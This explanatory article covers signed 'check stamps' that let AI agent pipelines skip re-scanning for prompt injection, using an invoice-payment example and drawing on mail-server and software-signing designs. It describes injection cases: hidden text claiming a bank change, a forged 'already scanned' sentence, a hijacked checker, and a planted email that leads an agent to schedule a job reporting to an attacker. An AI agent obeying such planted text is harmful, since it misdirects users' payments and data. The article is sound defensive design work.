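# Check stamps between AI agents: how a "scanned" mark lets services skip a second inspection, and how it fails

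## What a check stamp is and where the idea comes from

A check stamp is a record that travels with a document or message and shows which program inspected it, when, under what rules and with what result. It lets a later service that can rely on the record accept the text without inspecting it again. Mail servers have used such records since the 2000s to avoid repeating virus scans. Companies that chain AI language models together now also have to decide whether to rely on an earlier inspection, because one document may pass through several models and an attacker's sentence could mislead any of them.

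Suppose a supplier emails an invoice to a company. The company's gateway, the server that receives all outside mail, scans the message and its PDF attachment for hidden instructions aimed at AI systems. It finds none, writes a stamp recording that result, and passes the invoice to an extraction agent, which pulls out the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account number. A summariser condenses these details and the covering note into three lines, which go into a shared memory that several of the company's agents read from and write to. Some days later, a payment agent reads the entry and sends the money.

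Each of the four services after the gateway can scan what it receives or rely on the gateway's scan, and the choice is much easier for some than for others. The extraction agent reads the same email and PDF as the gateway, so a second scan with the same program would repeat all the work and probably give the same answer. The summariser receives something the gateway never saw: a list of fields with a few sentences copied from the covering note. The shared memory receives a paragraph written after the gateway's scan. The payment agent then acts on that paragraph, perhaps a week later, when a mistake costs money.

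If the last four of the five services rely on the stamp, the invoice is scanned once instead of five times, and the stamp is verified four times. Verifying a short record normally takes far less computing than running a model over a document. But if the gateway's scan misses a harmful invoice, no other service inspects it on its way to the bank.

### Agents, checkers and keys

An agent, in this setting, is a language model with tools that let it act as well as produce text, for example by sending email, querying a database or moving money. *SIEVE* (2025), a proposal for defending such systems, uses the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a bill. Planted text is dangerous here because an agent that goes wrong can lose money or leak data, while a plain chatbot would only print a bad answer.

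Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in content an AI model will read, so that the model acts on the attacker's wishes instead of its user's. In the invoice, it might be a line of white type on a white background telling the finance assistant that the supplier has changed banks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that reviews what agents are about to do, treats text as an injection if it addresses the AI agent, gives it instructions, and would not normally appear in that type of file or email.

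A checker is the program or model that inspects content and gives the verdict a stamp records. It may be a pattern matcher, like a virus scanner, or another language model. *Agent-Sentry* gives a model the user's original request, the risky action under review and excerpts from the retrieved data, and asks it to judge whether hidden instructions have hijacked the agent. A checker can judge an action, as this model does, or a document, as the gateway does in the invoice example. The receiver is the service that later reads the stamp and decides whether to accept the content without a new scan.

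Every checker passes some harmful items as clean, and the share it passes is its miss rate. With a hypothetical miss rate of 5 per cent, a checker would pass 50 of every 1,000 poisoned invoices as clean and give them genuine stamps.

In cryptography, a digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from content. If one digit of the invoice's account number changes, the digest changes too. If the gateway puts the invoice's digest in the stamp, the extraction agent can compute the digest of its own copy and compare the two to check whether it has the file that the gateway scanned.

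Anyone can compute a digest, so a digest alone does not show who wrote the stamp. A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that its maker computes with a secret key and a receiver verifies with the same key. A MAC prevents anyone without the key from forging stamps, but if the gateway shares its key with the summariser so that it can verify stamps, the summariser can also forge them.

A digital signature removes that problem by using two keys. The gateway signs with a private key that it never shares, and every receiver verifies the signature with a public key that can't be used to sign.

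### The hygiene stamp

The idea of remembering a clean verdict is older than AI agents, and the evidence for how it works in practice comes from virus and spam filtering. That evidence applies to AI pipelines where a program likewise skips an inspection because a record shows that another program has already done it. The earliest versions kept the record on the machine that did the scanning, so only that machine could use it. *Antivirus accelerator for computer networks*, a patent on faster virus scanning, describes server software that kept a cache of files it had found clean since the last reboot and did not rescan them unless they changed. A stamp travels with the content, so a different machine can use it.

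Email needed a stamp that travels with the message. *Email message hygiene stamp* (Costea, Longley and Pearson, 2010), a patent that Microsoft filed in August 2005, describes how mail moves inside a large company. A message crosses several servers before it reaches an inbox, and its route can vary because a routing server may be down. Filtering takes a lot of computing power, but some filters need information that only certain servers hold, such as a user's preferences, so the company installs filters in many places. As a result, the same version of a filter may scan one message several times with no added benefit, while another message may take a route that skips a required filter.

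The patent's remedy is for each filter to write a small record onto the message. The example record has five fields: the filter's identifier, the filter's version, the version of the virus signatures it used, the result, and the type of scan (such as "quick scan" or "deep inspection").

1. It determines whether the message came from a trusted source. A directory server holds the list of servers whose stamps the others may accept.
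2. If the source is untrusted, it removes every stamp on the message, runs all its installed filters and writes new stamps.
3. If the source is trusted, each installed filter looks for a stamp with its own identifier. When the stamp shows the same version of the filter or a newer one, the filter skips the message.
4. When the stamp shows an older version, or when there is no stamp, the filter scans the message and writes a stamp of its own.
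5. Before a message leaves for an untrusted destination, the server removes all the stamps.

Costea and colleagues trace one message through the scheme as it passes four filters and is scanned three times. On the edge server, version 1 of filter A finds no stamp, so it scans the message and stamps it. The next server also runs version 1 of filter A, which finds that stamp and skips the scan. The same server runs version 2 of filter B, which finds no filter B stamp, so it scans the message and adds one. The mailbox server runs version 3 of filter B, which scans the message again because the filter B stamp is from an older version.

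When a message arrives, the reader's email program can also check its stamps against the company's security policy, which lists the stamps a message should have. If one is missing or records a failure, the program can warn the reader, or alert an administrator that some route through the network may be insecure. In the invoice pipeline, a payment agent could similarly refuse any invoice that arrives without the gateway's stamp.

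Neither the patent's claims, which define what it protects, nor its description mentions a digest or a cryptographic signature. The word "signature" appears only in "virus signature", a pattern scanners use to recognise a known virus. A hygiene stamp is therefore plain data. The patent allows it to be placed in a header, an attachment, the subject line or the message body, and anyone able to edit the message could type one. The stamp also isn't tied to the particular text that was scanned. If a trusted server altered a message after the scan, through a fault or a break-in, it would pass the message on with the old stamp, and the next filter would skip scanning it. The whole scheme depends on step 1, the decision about whose stamps to accept.

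The skip rule compares only the filter's identifier and version. It does not check which virus signatures the scan used, although the stamp records them. The example stamp has no field for the time of the scan.

Cryptographic stamps had already been proposed by then. *Method and system for generating and using a virus free file certificate* (Le Pennec, Hericourt and Fieschi, 2005), an IBM patent first filed in January 2000, describes an authority that runs one or more antivirus programs on a file. If they find nothing, the authority hashes the file, encrypts the digest with its private key, and issues a certificate containing that signature, the list of programs it ran and a period of validity. A receiver verifies the certificate, hashes the file, compares the two digests, and checks whether the listed antivirus programs satisfy its own rules. *Method and system for controlling and filtering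 files using a virus-free certificate* (Le Pennec and Hericourt, 2006) uses the same certificate in a firewall, which forwards a file if the certificate is valid and the digest matches, and otherwise scans the file and attaches a new certificate. The Microsoft patent cites this firewall patent.

The plain stamp therefore looks like a deliberate choice, and a defensible one for a single company's mail servers. IBM's design can work between strangers, but someone has to run the authority, distribute keys and keep certificates current. Microsoft's design needs only a border and a list of trusted machines, so it stops making sense when there is no clear border. An invoice pipeline may well lack one. The extraction agent could run at one vendor and the payment agent at another, sharing a memory that a dozen other programs can write to.

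### The stamp at work in Exchange 2007

Microsoft's mail server software, Exchange Server 2007, used the same kind of scheme with an antivirus product, Forefront Security for Exchange Server. Edge Transport servers handled mail at the boundary with the internet, Hub Transport servers routed it inside the company, and Mailbox servers stored it. According to Microsoft's *Forefront Security for Exchange Server Best Practices*, by default the first Edge or Hub server to handle a message scanned and stamped it, and later servers did not scan it again. The Edge server scanned mail from the internet, and the first Hub server scanned outgoing and internal mail.

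Microsoft's deployment guide for Forefront sets three conditions for stamping a message. At least one antivirus engine must have scanned it. The scan must have found no virus, or Forefront must have cleaned or deleted what it found, so a stamp means the message is clean now, even if it arrived infected. If Forefront altered the message, it must also have succeeded in writing the altered version back to Exchange. Otherwise, the stamp could refer to a disinfected copy while the infected original was sent on.

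Items that never passed through a Hub server, such as those in public folders or the Sent Items folder, carried no stamp, so Forefront scanned them when someone first opened them. Forefront also scanned items stamped by another vendor's antivirus product, because it did not accept those stamps. Administrators could switch the stamp off if they wanted different servers to scan with different engines.

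Microsoft called the stamp "secure", and as in the patent, the security came from removing stamps at the organisation's border. Exchange stripped the stamp from all mail arriving from the internet, since mail from another organisation has no reason to carry it, and from all mail going out. Trend Micro, whose antivirus product stamps mail on later versions of Exchange, names the header that holds the stamp as X-MS-Exchange-Organization-AVStamp-Mailbox. Microsoft's *Understanding Header Firewall*, written for Exchange 2010, explains that a server removes any header beginning X-MS-Exchange-Organization- from an incoming message unless the connection it arrived on has a specific permission to keep such headers.

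Exchangepedia's *Header Firewall* (July 2007) reports a small test of this defence, using incoming messages that carried headers of this family, including an invented one that Exchange does not use. Exchange removed them all. This was one administrator's test on one installation, but it shows the stripping step working against forged headers. The weak point is the permission. If an administrator granted it by mistake to a connection open to the internet, Exchange would keep a stranger's headers, and a forged stamp would look like a genuine one.

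Microsoft took that risk to reduce the load on its servers. Before the move to Exchange 2007, its own IT department ran six internet gateways that received up to 13 million messages a day and blocked more than 10.5 million of them. That left about 2.5 million messages a day, and each extra server that scanned them all would have added about as many scans again. To limit the load on those gateways, the department had done no virus scanning on them. After the move, its Edge servers scanned and stamped messages, its Hub servers skipped any message that had a stamp, and it installed no Forefront on its Mailbox servers. Faster 64-bit machines also account for part of the change.

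By running Forefront only on its Edge and Hub servers, the company gave up a second scan after delivery, even if an attack later turned out to have come through. Forefront on the Mailbox servers could have rescanned stored mail after a scanner update. The practice of stamping scanned mail continued after Forefront ended. Trellix's *Transport scan settings*, a documentation page for another mail security product, recommends a "Transport Scan Stamp" so that the mailbox server does not scan the same emails again.

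### Inspection and origin

A check stamp is a record of inspection. It is easy to confuse with a record of origin, which shows where a message came from, and mail systems produce both. The Exchange headers include the result of Sender ID, a test that compares the internet address a message came from with the domain in the sender's address. They also include a spam confidence level, a score from 0 to 9 that rates how suspicious the message looks. A message full of spam can still pass the Sender ID test. Exchange uses the Sender ID result when it computes the spam score, which is reasonable because origin is evidence about content, but that evidence is weak when a trustworthy sender is using an untrustworthy computer.

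Microsoft's IT department kept a list of business partners whose mail skipped the spam filters, because wrongly flagging a partner's message does real harm. It still ran the virus scanner on everything those partners sent. This was sensible, because a known partner is unlikely to send spam but may well forward an infected file without knowing it.

The invoice PDF could likewise contain an injection even if the supplier is genuine and has sent correct invoices for ten years, and the email really came from its server. An intruder may control the supplier's mailbox, or a clerk there may have pasted in text from somewhere else. A signature from the supplier would confirm who sent the invoice, but not whether it contains an injection.

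Le Pennec and colleagues describe two certificates that look alike but certify different things. In an ordinary identity certificate, an authority signs a statement that a public key belongs to a named user. In their virus-free certificate, the authority signs a statement that it ran certain programs on a file and declared the file free of viruses. The cryptography is much the same, so a receiver that checks only whether the signature is valid could mistake one for the other.

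The two questions overlap in one place, because a stamp also has an origin. Before relying on the gateway's verdict, the payment agent needs to know that the gateway wrote it. A signature or a well-guarded border can establish that, but neither shows that the verdict is right or still applies to the text the agent received.

### How a stamp can mislead

In the invoice pipeline, a payment agent that relies on the gateway's stamp can go wrong in six ways.

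- The text changed after the check. Someone edits the account number once the gateway has finished, and the stamp stays on the file.
- An agent rewrote the text. The gateway scanned a PDF and the payment agent reads a three-line summary that no checker has seen. Warnings can vanish on the way as well: Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that summarisers and memory steps often drop or weaken an "unverified" mark in ordinary handoffs, with no attacker involved.
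- An attacker forged the stamp. The crudest forgery is a sentence in the invoice itself, claiming that the gateway has already scanned it.
- An attacker hijacked the checker. The gateway's software, or the model inside it, gives the verdict the attacker wants, and the gateway then signs that verdict with its real key.
- The verdict is old. The gateway scanned the invoice in March, its makers taught it to recognise a new kind of injection in April, and the payment agent reads the March stamp in May.
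- The verdict was wrong from the start. The gateway worked as designed, its key was safe and nobody touched the file, but this invoice fell within the miss rate, and any test of the stamp's authenticity will succeed.

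## How a stamp is built, issued and verified

A receiver can detect four of these six failures by comparing the stamp with the text it holds, the current time and its own list of trusted checkers. If the stamp has the right fields, changed text, rewritten text, a forged stamp and an old verdict all cause a mismatch. The receiver can't detect a hijacked checker or a working checker that misses a problem this way, because in both cases the gateway signs the same fields it would sign for a clean invoice.

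### The nine fields

A stamp for the invoice needs nine fields, and each one closes a particular gap.

- Digest of the content, computed over its canonical form. Without it, anyone who can edit messages can move a genuine stamp from a clean invoice to a poisoned one. Microsoft's hygiene stamp had this weakness.
- Checker identity and version. Without the identity, a receiver may take a virus scan for an injection scan. Without the version, it can't refuse stamps from a release that turned out to be faulty.
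- Rules applied. For a pattern matcher these are its patterns, and for a language model its instructions and the score at which it raises an alarm. The same program with a laxer threshold passes more poisoned invoices, and its name and version don't reveal the difference.
- Verdict. If the stamp records only that a scan took place, a receiver may accept an invoice in which the scan found an injection.
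- Parts covered. A PDF can hold visible text, hidden text, comments and images. If the gateway read only the text and the extraction agent also reads images, an instruction drawn inside the supplier's logo reaches the model unscanned, under a genuine stamp.
- Intended receiver. The gateway might run a quick scan for a search index, where a miss costs little. Without this field, the payment agent could accept the stamp from that quick scan.
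- Issue time. If the company learns that a checker was broken from Tuesday to Thursday, it needs this field to find the stamps from those days.
- Expiry. Without it, a stamp from March is still good in December unless every receiver has its own rule about age.
- One-time number, a random number that the checker never uses twice. Without it, someone inside the network can copy an invoice together with its stamp, present both again next week, and perhaps get a second payment.

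The checker joins the fields together and signs the result:

$$d = H(C(m)), \qquad F = (d,\ c,\ r,\ v,\ p,\ a,\ t_1,\ t_2,\ n), \qquad S = \big(F,\ \mathrm{Sign}_{k}(E(F))\big)$$

Here $m$ is the content, $C$ puts it into canonical form, $H$ is the hash function, and $d$ is the resulting digest. The other letters in $F$ are the remaining eight fields in the order listed. $E$ joins all nine fields into one string of bytes, $k$ is the gateway's private key, and $S$ is the finished stamp.

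The joining step $E$ must keep the boundaries between fields clear. If it wrote the fields one after another, checker version 4 with rules version 12 and checker version 41 with rules version 2 would both give the string 412. An attacker could then present a genuine signature for checker version 4 as one for version 41. Cendyne's *Do not recommend* (2022), a blog post on encoding mistakes of this kind, advises adding delimiters that encode the length of each value. The two cases then give different strings, 1:4 2:12 and 2:41 1:2.

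DSSE, an envelope format from software signing, works this way. According to Sigstore's *package dsse*, the signature covers a fixed label, the length of the payload's type, the type, the length of the payload, and the payload. The gateway may sign other records, such as delivery receipts, with the same key, and signing the type prevents anyone from passing one of those off as a check stamp.

### A stamp for the invoice

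Suppose the supplier's email arrives on Monday 9 March 2026 with a two-page PDF. The gateway's stamp for the PDF might look like the example below, which uses invented values and shortens the long ones.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Digest | SHA-256 (a standard hash function): 9f2c…41ab |
| Checker | Mail gateway, injection scanner, version 4.2 |
| Rules | Injection rules of 8 March 2026, with the digest of the rules file: 77e0…c3d9 |
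| Verdict | No injection found |
| Parts covered | Visible text, hidden text and comments on pages 1 and 2; no images |
| Intended receivers | Extraction agent, payment agent |
| Issue time | 9 March 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Expiry | 16 March 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| One-time number | c81e…07f5 |
| Signature | 5b90…e21c (64 bytes, from the gateway's private key) |

The covering note is a separate text with its own digest, so it needs its own stamp. The seven-day expiry is only an example; the right period depends on how often the scanner's rules change.

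To issue the stamp, the gateway follows these steps.

1. Put the PDF into canonical form and keep that copy.
2. Scan that copy, and note which parts the scanner managed to read.
3. If the scan crashed or ran out of time, stop and issue no stamp.
4. Compute the digest from the copy that the scanner read. If the gateway removed anything harmful, scan the cleaned copy and compute the digest from that.
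5. Fill in the other fields and draw a new one-time number.
6. Join the fields with their lengths and sign the result.
7. Send the stamp out-of-band, in a header or a separate record, and never as a sentence in the text that a model will read.

The extraction agent verifies the stamp with ordinary code before its language model sees the invoice.

1. Look for a stamp in the agreed place. If there is none, treat the invoice as "not checked".
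2. Look up the checker in the agent's own list of trusted checkers, and take the public key from that list.
3. Verify the signature over the fields.
4. Compute the digest from the bytes that the model is about to read, and compare it with the digest in the stamp.
5. Confirm that the checker's version and rules are recent enough, that the parts covered include everything the model will read, and that the verdict is clean.
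6. Confirm that the agent is among the intended receivers and that the stamp has not expired.
7. If the agent is about to do something it must not repeat, such as paying, look up the one-time number in a permanent record of used numbers. If the number is new, add it in the same operation.
8. If any step fails, treat the invoice as "not checked", and either scan it or refuse it. If every step succeeds, give the model the same bytes that went into step 4.

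Step 4 is easy to get wrong because the email may carry a digest in a header next to the stamp. Comparing that digest with the one in the stamp shows only that the two match each other, not that they match the file. Software-signing tools require the receiver to supply its own values. For example, SignPath's documented command for verifying its records has the user enter the file's digest, the expected verifier, the public key and the expected resource. Step 8 matters because if the agent verifies one copy and then fetches the PDF again from a shared folder, someone may have replaced the file in between.

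Labeling a message with a missing or broken stamp "not checked" gives an attacker the least to gain, because removing or damaging the stamp then leads only to another scan. A missing or broken stamp is evidence of neither safety nor an attack, since a mail server may have reformatted the message or the stamp may have expired. Stamps that record a failed scan are useful warnings, but an attacker can delete them, so a receiver can't treat a message as clean just because it doesn't carry one. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, has a similar guideline that deleting or ignoring an optional field in a build record should not turn a refusal into an acceptance.

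In the invoice pipeline, the extraction agent opens the PDF at 09:15 on Monday, and every step succeeds for the text. If its model also reads images, step 5 fails for the images, and the agent has to scan them itself. The payment agent reads a three-line summary from the shared memory. Step 4 fails because the summary's digest does not match the PDF's, even though there has been no attack. The payment agent can scan the summary, or it can fetch the original PDF, verify its stamp, and compare the account number with the one in memory. After 09:14 on 16 March, the stamp fails for the PDF too.

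### Shared keys or signatures

The gateway could use a MAC in place of the signature, with almost the same fields and steps. But anyone who can verify a MAC can also forge it, so if ten services share one key, any of them can produce a valid stamp. An attacker who wants a clean stamp on a poisoned invoice could then break into the least protected of the ten instead of the gateway.

The gateway can reduce the problem by sharing a different key with each of ten receivers and attaching ten tags to each invoice. A break-in at the summariser then doesn't help anyone forge stamps for the payment agent. If all ten services issue stamps as well as read them, each pair needs its own secret key, for a total of 45. With signatures, they need ten private keys, one per service, and the public keys are not secret.

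Even with separate MAC keys, an auditor can't tell which of the two parties sharing a key made a given tag. If a poisoned invoice gets through with a clean stamp, the gateway and the payment agent both hold the key, so either could have written the stamp. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, gives this kind of dispute as the reason for signed records, since the party questioned about an AI system's decision is often the one that kept the log.

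MACs are faster to compute than signatures, but both take well under a millisecond for a record this short, so the difference rarely matters compared with the time needed to run a model over a document. A MAC is a good choice when a service verifies its own stamps, for example when the gateway receives an attachment that it scanned an hour ago. Between services, a signature is worth the slightly longer computing time.

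To check a stamp's signature, the verifier needs the right public key. The stamp may include a copy for convenience, but an attacker can generate a new key pair, sign a false stamp with the private key and enclose the public key, and the signature will verify. Chueayen therefore requires the verifier to obtain the key separately and check that the enclosed copy matches. SLSA requires receivers to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier, so a key accepted for one company's checks can't be used to sign for another's.

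The receiver's list can also limit how far it trusts each key. In an example from SLSA's *Source*, a guide to verifying source code, one system claims SLSA's third security level, but the receiver trusts it only up to the second. Similarly, a payment agent's list could accept the gateway's verdict on email attachments but ignore its verdict on shared memory entries, which the gateway never sees.

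### Carrying the stamp or looking it up

The company could keep verdicts in a central table instead of sending the stamp with the invoice. The gateway would store each verdict under the invoice's digest, and a receiver would compute the digest of its own copy and look up the entry. Some software tools already work like this. An openSUSE manual page describes a command that computes a file's digest, using SHA-256 by default, and fetches the matching attestations from GitHub.

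A carried stamp is quicker to check than a record in a central table, because the receiver needs only the stamp, the content and a public key it already has. Each table lookup adds a trip across the network. On a company's own network, that trip usually takes milliseconds, which is short compared with a model scan but matters more to a service that reads thousands of short messages.

Outages are a bigger drawback. If the table goes down, every receiver has to treat every invoice as "not checked". Each invoice is then scanned five times instead of once, so the company must either keep enough spare computing power for five times the usual scanning load or delay payments. Accepting invoices unchecked until the table is back would be worse, because an attacker could take the table down to get a poisoned invoice through.

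Both designs leak some information. The operator of a table can see which service opened which document and when. A carried stamp travels with the document and shows outsiders which scanner and rules they have to get past, which is a good reason to strip stamps from outgoing mail, as Exchange did.

The digest can also reveal easily guessed content. Chueayen warns that an attacker can hash likely candidates until one matches. Suppose someone sees the digest of the three-line summary and knows everything in it except the amount, which is below £100,000. There are about ten million possible amounts to the penny, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in seconds. Hashing with a secret key prevents this, but then only services with that key can recompute the digest.

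The strongest argument for storing stamps in a table is that the company can withdraw them. If it finds that version 4.2 of the scanner was faulty, it can delete that version's entries, and receivers will no longer find those stamps when they look them up. Stamps carried with messages stay in inboxes and archives that the company may not control, and receivers that don't check a list of withdrawn stamps will accept them until they expire.

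A mixture probably suits the invoice pipeline best. The extraction agent can rely on the carried stamp, while the payment agent also checks the table before it pays, because it handles fewer items and can do more damage. The table entries should be signed too, because otherwise anyone who can write to the table can issue a stamp.

### Formats from software signing

None of the published formats described here has all nine fields. The closest come from software signing, where a receiver also accepts a file because a signed record shows that someone has already verified it. Evidence from software signing applies to record-keeping in AI pipelines, but not to how well a scanner recognises an injection.

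The basic building block is the statement defined by in-toto, a framework for recording how people and programs produce a piece of software. Under the *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject (one or more files with their digests), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the details of the claim). Receivers match files only by digest. The file name is optional, and the specification gives a vulnerability scan as a case for leaving it out, since the result applies whatever the file is called.

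An in-toto statement may list several digests of a file, each computed with a different hash function, and the receiver needs to match only one. This is risky if one of the functions is weak. For example, attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest, so a receiver that still accepts MD5 could match a poisoned file to a clean file's stamp. The specification leaves it to the producer and receiver to agree on which hash functions to accept.

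A predicate type for scan results already exists. Xygeni's *Attestation format* describes a vulnerability report that records the scanner, how it was run, the databases it used, each finding and its severity, and the time of the scan. An injection scan would need much the same information, with injection rules in place of the vulnerability databases.

AgentShield, a security scanner for the extensions that people install in AI agents, writes its scan result as an in-toto statement and puts it in a DSSE envelope. It scans software rather than messages, so it could stamp a plug-in for the payment agent but not an invoice. According to its documentation page *Certification*, the basic command produces an envelope with an empty list of signatures, and the user must supply a private key to get a signed one. The page warns that an unsigned envelope doesn't prove who made it or whether anyone has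 altered it since. A receiver that checks only that an envelope is present would accept one from anybody.

An AgentShield envelope can have a valid signature even if the scan found problems. It includes a summary of the findings and a summary of any that someone chose to suppress. The receiver has to read the verdict and decide whether to accept the suppressions.

SLSA's Verification Summary Attestation is the format closest in purpose to a check stamp. A verifier checks a piece of software and the signed records about it against a policy, then publishes one signed summary. A receiver that trusts the verifier can rely on the summary without examining the records itself. In a 2026 post, SLSA explained that few organisations can re-verify every record for all the software they depend on, and that a signed summary from a trusted verifier makes the job manageable. Oracle's *Verification Summary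 Attestations* describes Macaron, a tool that issues these summaries partly so that users can store and reuse the results of resource-intensive checks.

A summary must include the digest of the software, the verifier's identity, the policy, the result (passed or failed), the security levels that the software met, and the address of the resource the summary applies to. SLSA's procedure for verifying a summary has seven required steps.

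1. Verify the signature with a key from a list set up in advance.
2. Compare the digest in the summary with that of the software.
3. Confirm that the record is a verification summary.
4. Confirm that the verifier in the summary matches the key.
5. Compare the resource address with the expected one.
6. Confirm that the result is a pass.
7. Confirm that the levels are the expected ones.

According to SLSA's guide to source code, comparing the digest stops an attacker from attaching the summary of a good version to a bad one, and comparing the resource address stops the attacker from offering someone else's project of the same name. The second case has a parallel in the invoice pipeline, where a clean invoice from one supplier could turn up in another supplier's file.

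The summary has no expiry, no one-time number and no field for the intended receiver. The time of verification has been optional since version 1.1, so a valid summary may not show how old it is. A company could add the missing fields as extensions, but under SLSA's rules receivers ignore fields they don't recognise. A standard verification program would therefore ignore the added expiry and accept the stamp years later. It is safer to define a new in-toto predicate type for check stamps, because programs that don't know the type then fail to verify the stamp and treat the content as "not checked".

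### Receipts for AI decisions

Several people have proposed signed records designed for AI systems. Four of these proposals were published or updated in August 2026 as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and none of the four is a standard. Each is an individual proposal with one author and expires in early 2027 unless renewed.

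Chueayen's draft defines a receipt that records whether a request to a language model was allowed or blocked. The receipt contains the request's digest, the model, the outcome, the policies applied, a time and a signature. Any other top-level field makes the receipt invalid, which is the opposite of SLSA's rule. This prevents verifiers from skipping an expiry date they don't understand, but a company can't add an expiry date without a new version of the format.

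The draft states that a valid receipt proves only that the holder of the key signed its fields. The issuer chooses the timestamp, so the receipt doesn't prove when it was signed. The format has no way to revoke a key. It also requires a field for the money a decision saved, which is kept for compatibility with older systems, but the draft instructs verifiers not to treat that number as proof of any saving.

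This receipt wouldn't work well as a stamp for the invoice because its digest covers the whole request to the model, including settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the next agent puts the same invoice into a different prompt, or changes the temperature from 0.2 to 0.3, the digest no longer matches. A stamp that several services can use needs a digest of the invoice alone.

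The other three drafts describe records of what agents did or were allowed to do. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) covers decisions about whether an agent may use a tool or resource. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapts an existing design for supply-chain records to agents' actions and the verdicts on them. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) links each receipt to the previous one by its digest, so a reader with the whole chain can detect if earlier entries were removed or reordered.

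Chaining is useful for an audit, but it doesn't force the issuer to record everything. Chueayen says of the optional chain in his format that an issuer can leave a decision out from the start. A payment agent deciding about one invoice also gains little from a chain, because it needs to know only about that invoice.

### An approval that works once

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) specifies a record with the two fields that the SLSA summary and Chueayen's receipt lack: an expiry and a single-use number. The paper is about AI agents that run continuously on their owner's computer. In its main example, an attacker's email recommends a "daily health check" and includes a web address. The agent saves a summary of the email to memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports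 to the attacker's address.

Their defence is a gate, ordinary code outside the model, which stops an action of this kind unless all the data behind it came from trusted sources or the owner has approved that exact action. The approval has four parts, written $g = (\delta_g, \nu_g, t_g, q_g)$: the digest of the action, a one-time number, an expiry and the issuer. The gate computes the digest of the proposed action itself:

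$$\delta(\alpha) = H(\text{kind},\ \text{inputs},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{target},\ \text{device})$$

The inputs are identifiers for everything that may have influenced the action, including the saved note. The gate accepts the approval if the two digests match, the approval has not expired, the issuer is a trusted owner on the right device, and nobody has used the number before. The gate then marks the number as used. The approval must arrive through a separate channel that the model cannot write to.

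For the invoice, such an approval would permit one payment of one amount to one account. Changing a digit of the account number would change the digest, and a second attempt with the same approval would fail. Maloyan and Namiot point out that without the one-time number, one approval would allow the same action repeatedly until it expired. The record of used numbers also has to survive a restart. It has to handle simultaneous requests one at a time, or two copies of the payment agent could both use the same approval.

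The approval records the owner's consent, not the result of a scan, and an owner who misreads the screen can approve a payment to the wrong account. So far, Maloyan and Namiot have only written a reference version of the gate and connected part of the design to simplified copies of one agent's scheduling code, with 42 tests in all. They have not deployed the design or tested it against an attacker who adapts to it. Their proof that the gate works depends on seven assumptions about the system around it, including that every relevant read and write passes through the monitoring code.

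A one-time number works differently in a check stamp, because several services are supposed to use the same stamp. If the extraction agent's use of the number cancelled it for everyone, the payment agent would have to scan the PDF again despite the stamp. Each receiver should therefore keep its own record of used numbers, and only for actions it must not repeat. The payment agent needs a record to avoid paying twice, but the extraction agent doesn't, because extracting an invoice's fields twice does no harm. The one-time number won't prevent a double payment if the supplier emails the invoice again, because the gateway will scan the new copy and issue a new stamp, so the payment agent also needs to compare invoice numbers.

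The table sets the three most fully specified records against the nine fields.

| Field | SLSA summary | Chueayen's receipt | Maloyan and Namiot's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | Of the software | Of the whole request | Of the action |
| Checker and version | Identity required, version optional | Public key only | Issuer only |
| Rules applied | Required | List of policies, which may be empty | None |
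| Verdict | Passed or failed, with levels | Allowed, blocked or suppressed | Implied by the approval |
| Parts covered | None | None | None |
| Intended receiver | None, but has a resource address | None | Device, through the digest |
| Issue time | Optional | Required | None |
| Expiry | None | None | Required |
| One-time number | None | Unique identifier, but no rule against reuse | Required |

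All three lack a field for recording which parts were checked. That is reasonable for a record about a software package or an action, because the digest and the decision apply to the whole thing. But a scanner that reads a PDF's text and skips its images has checked only part of what the digest covers, so anyone adapting these formats to documents has to add that field.

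## Text that changes, or reads differently, after the check

A stamp covers the invoice as it was when the gateway scanned it, but the payment agent acts on the invoice as it is minutes or days later. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. It was a known problem in operating systems long before AI agents existed.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example from Unix. A program with special privileges checks whether a user may access the file at a certain path, then opens the file at that path. Because a path is only a name, an attacker can make it point to a different file between the two steps, so that the program opens a file it never checked. One remedy is to get a direct reference to the file early and use it for every later step. Another is to have the operating system check and open the file in a single operation.

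The same paper states the failure as a condition. Let $s_c$ be the state of the world at the check, $s_u$ its state at the use, and $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ the thing that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The program is vulnerable when

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

For the invoice, $a$ might be "pay the account on this invoice", and $\mathrm{Bind}$ then gives the account number. If someone changes only the colour of the supplier's logo, the first half of the condition holds and the second doesn't. A digest is stricter than this condition because it changes whether someone edits the logo or the account number.

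Some of the failures below can happen without anyone editing the text. Two programs can read the same bytes differently, or a website can send each program different bytes.

### Edits between the scan and the reading

In the invoice pipeline, someone could replace the PDF in a shared folder after the gateway has scanned it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied how often an agent's ordinary work leaves room for a change like this in *Mind the Gap*. They started from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, chat, travel and office work. They removed the prompt injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, since the gap can only occur between a check and a later use. They named the remaining 66 tasks TOCTOU-Bench, short for "time of check to time of use". In 56 of them, one tool call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it not having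 changed. They also tried three countermeasures on the benchmark.

- Prompt rewriting. A language model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check something first and act on it later. The number of tasks with a vulnerable plan fell from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring. The model GPT-4o reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists the pairs of calls that could leave a gap. Ordinary code then watches for those pairs and halts the agent when one comes up. The monitor caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14 per cent of those in the agent's own plans.
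- Tool fusing. The two calls in a listed pair become one tool, so the model no longer stops to think between them. In the chat tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

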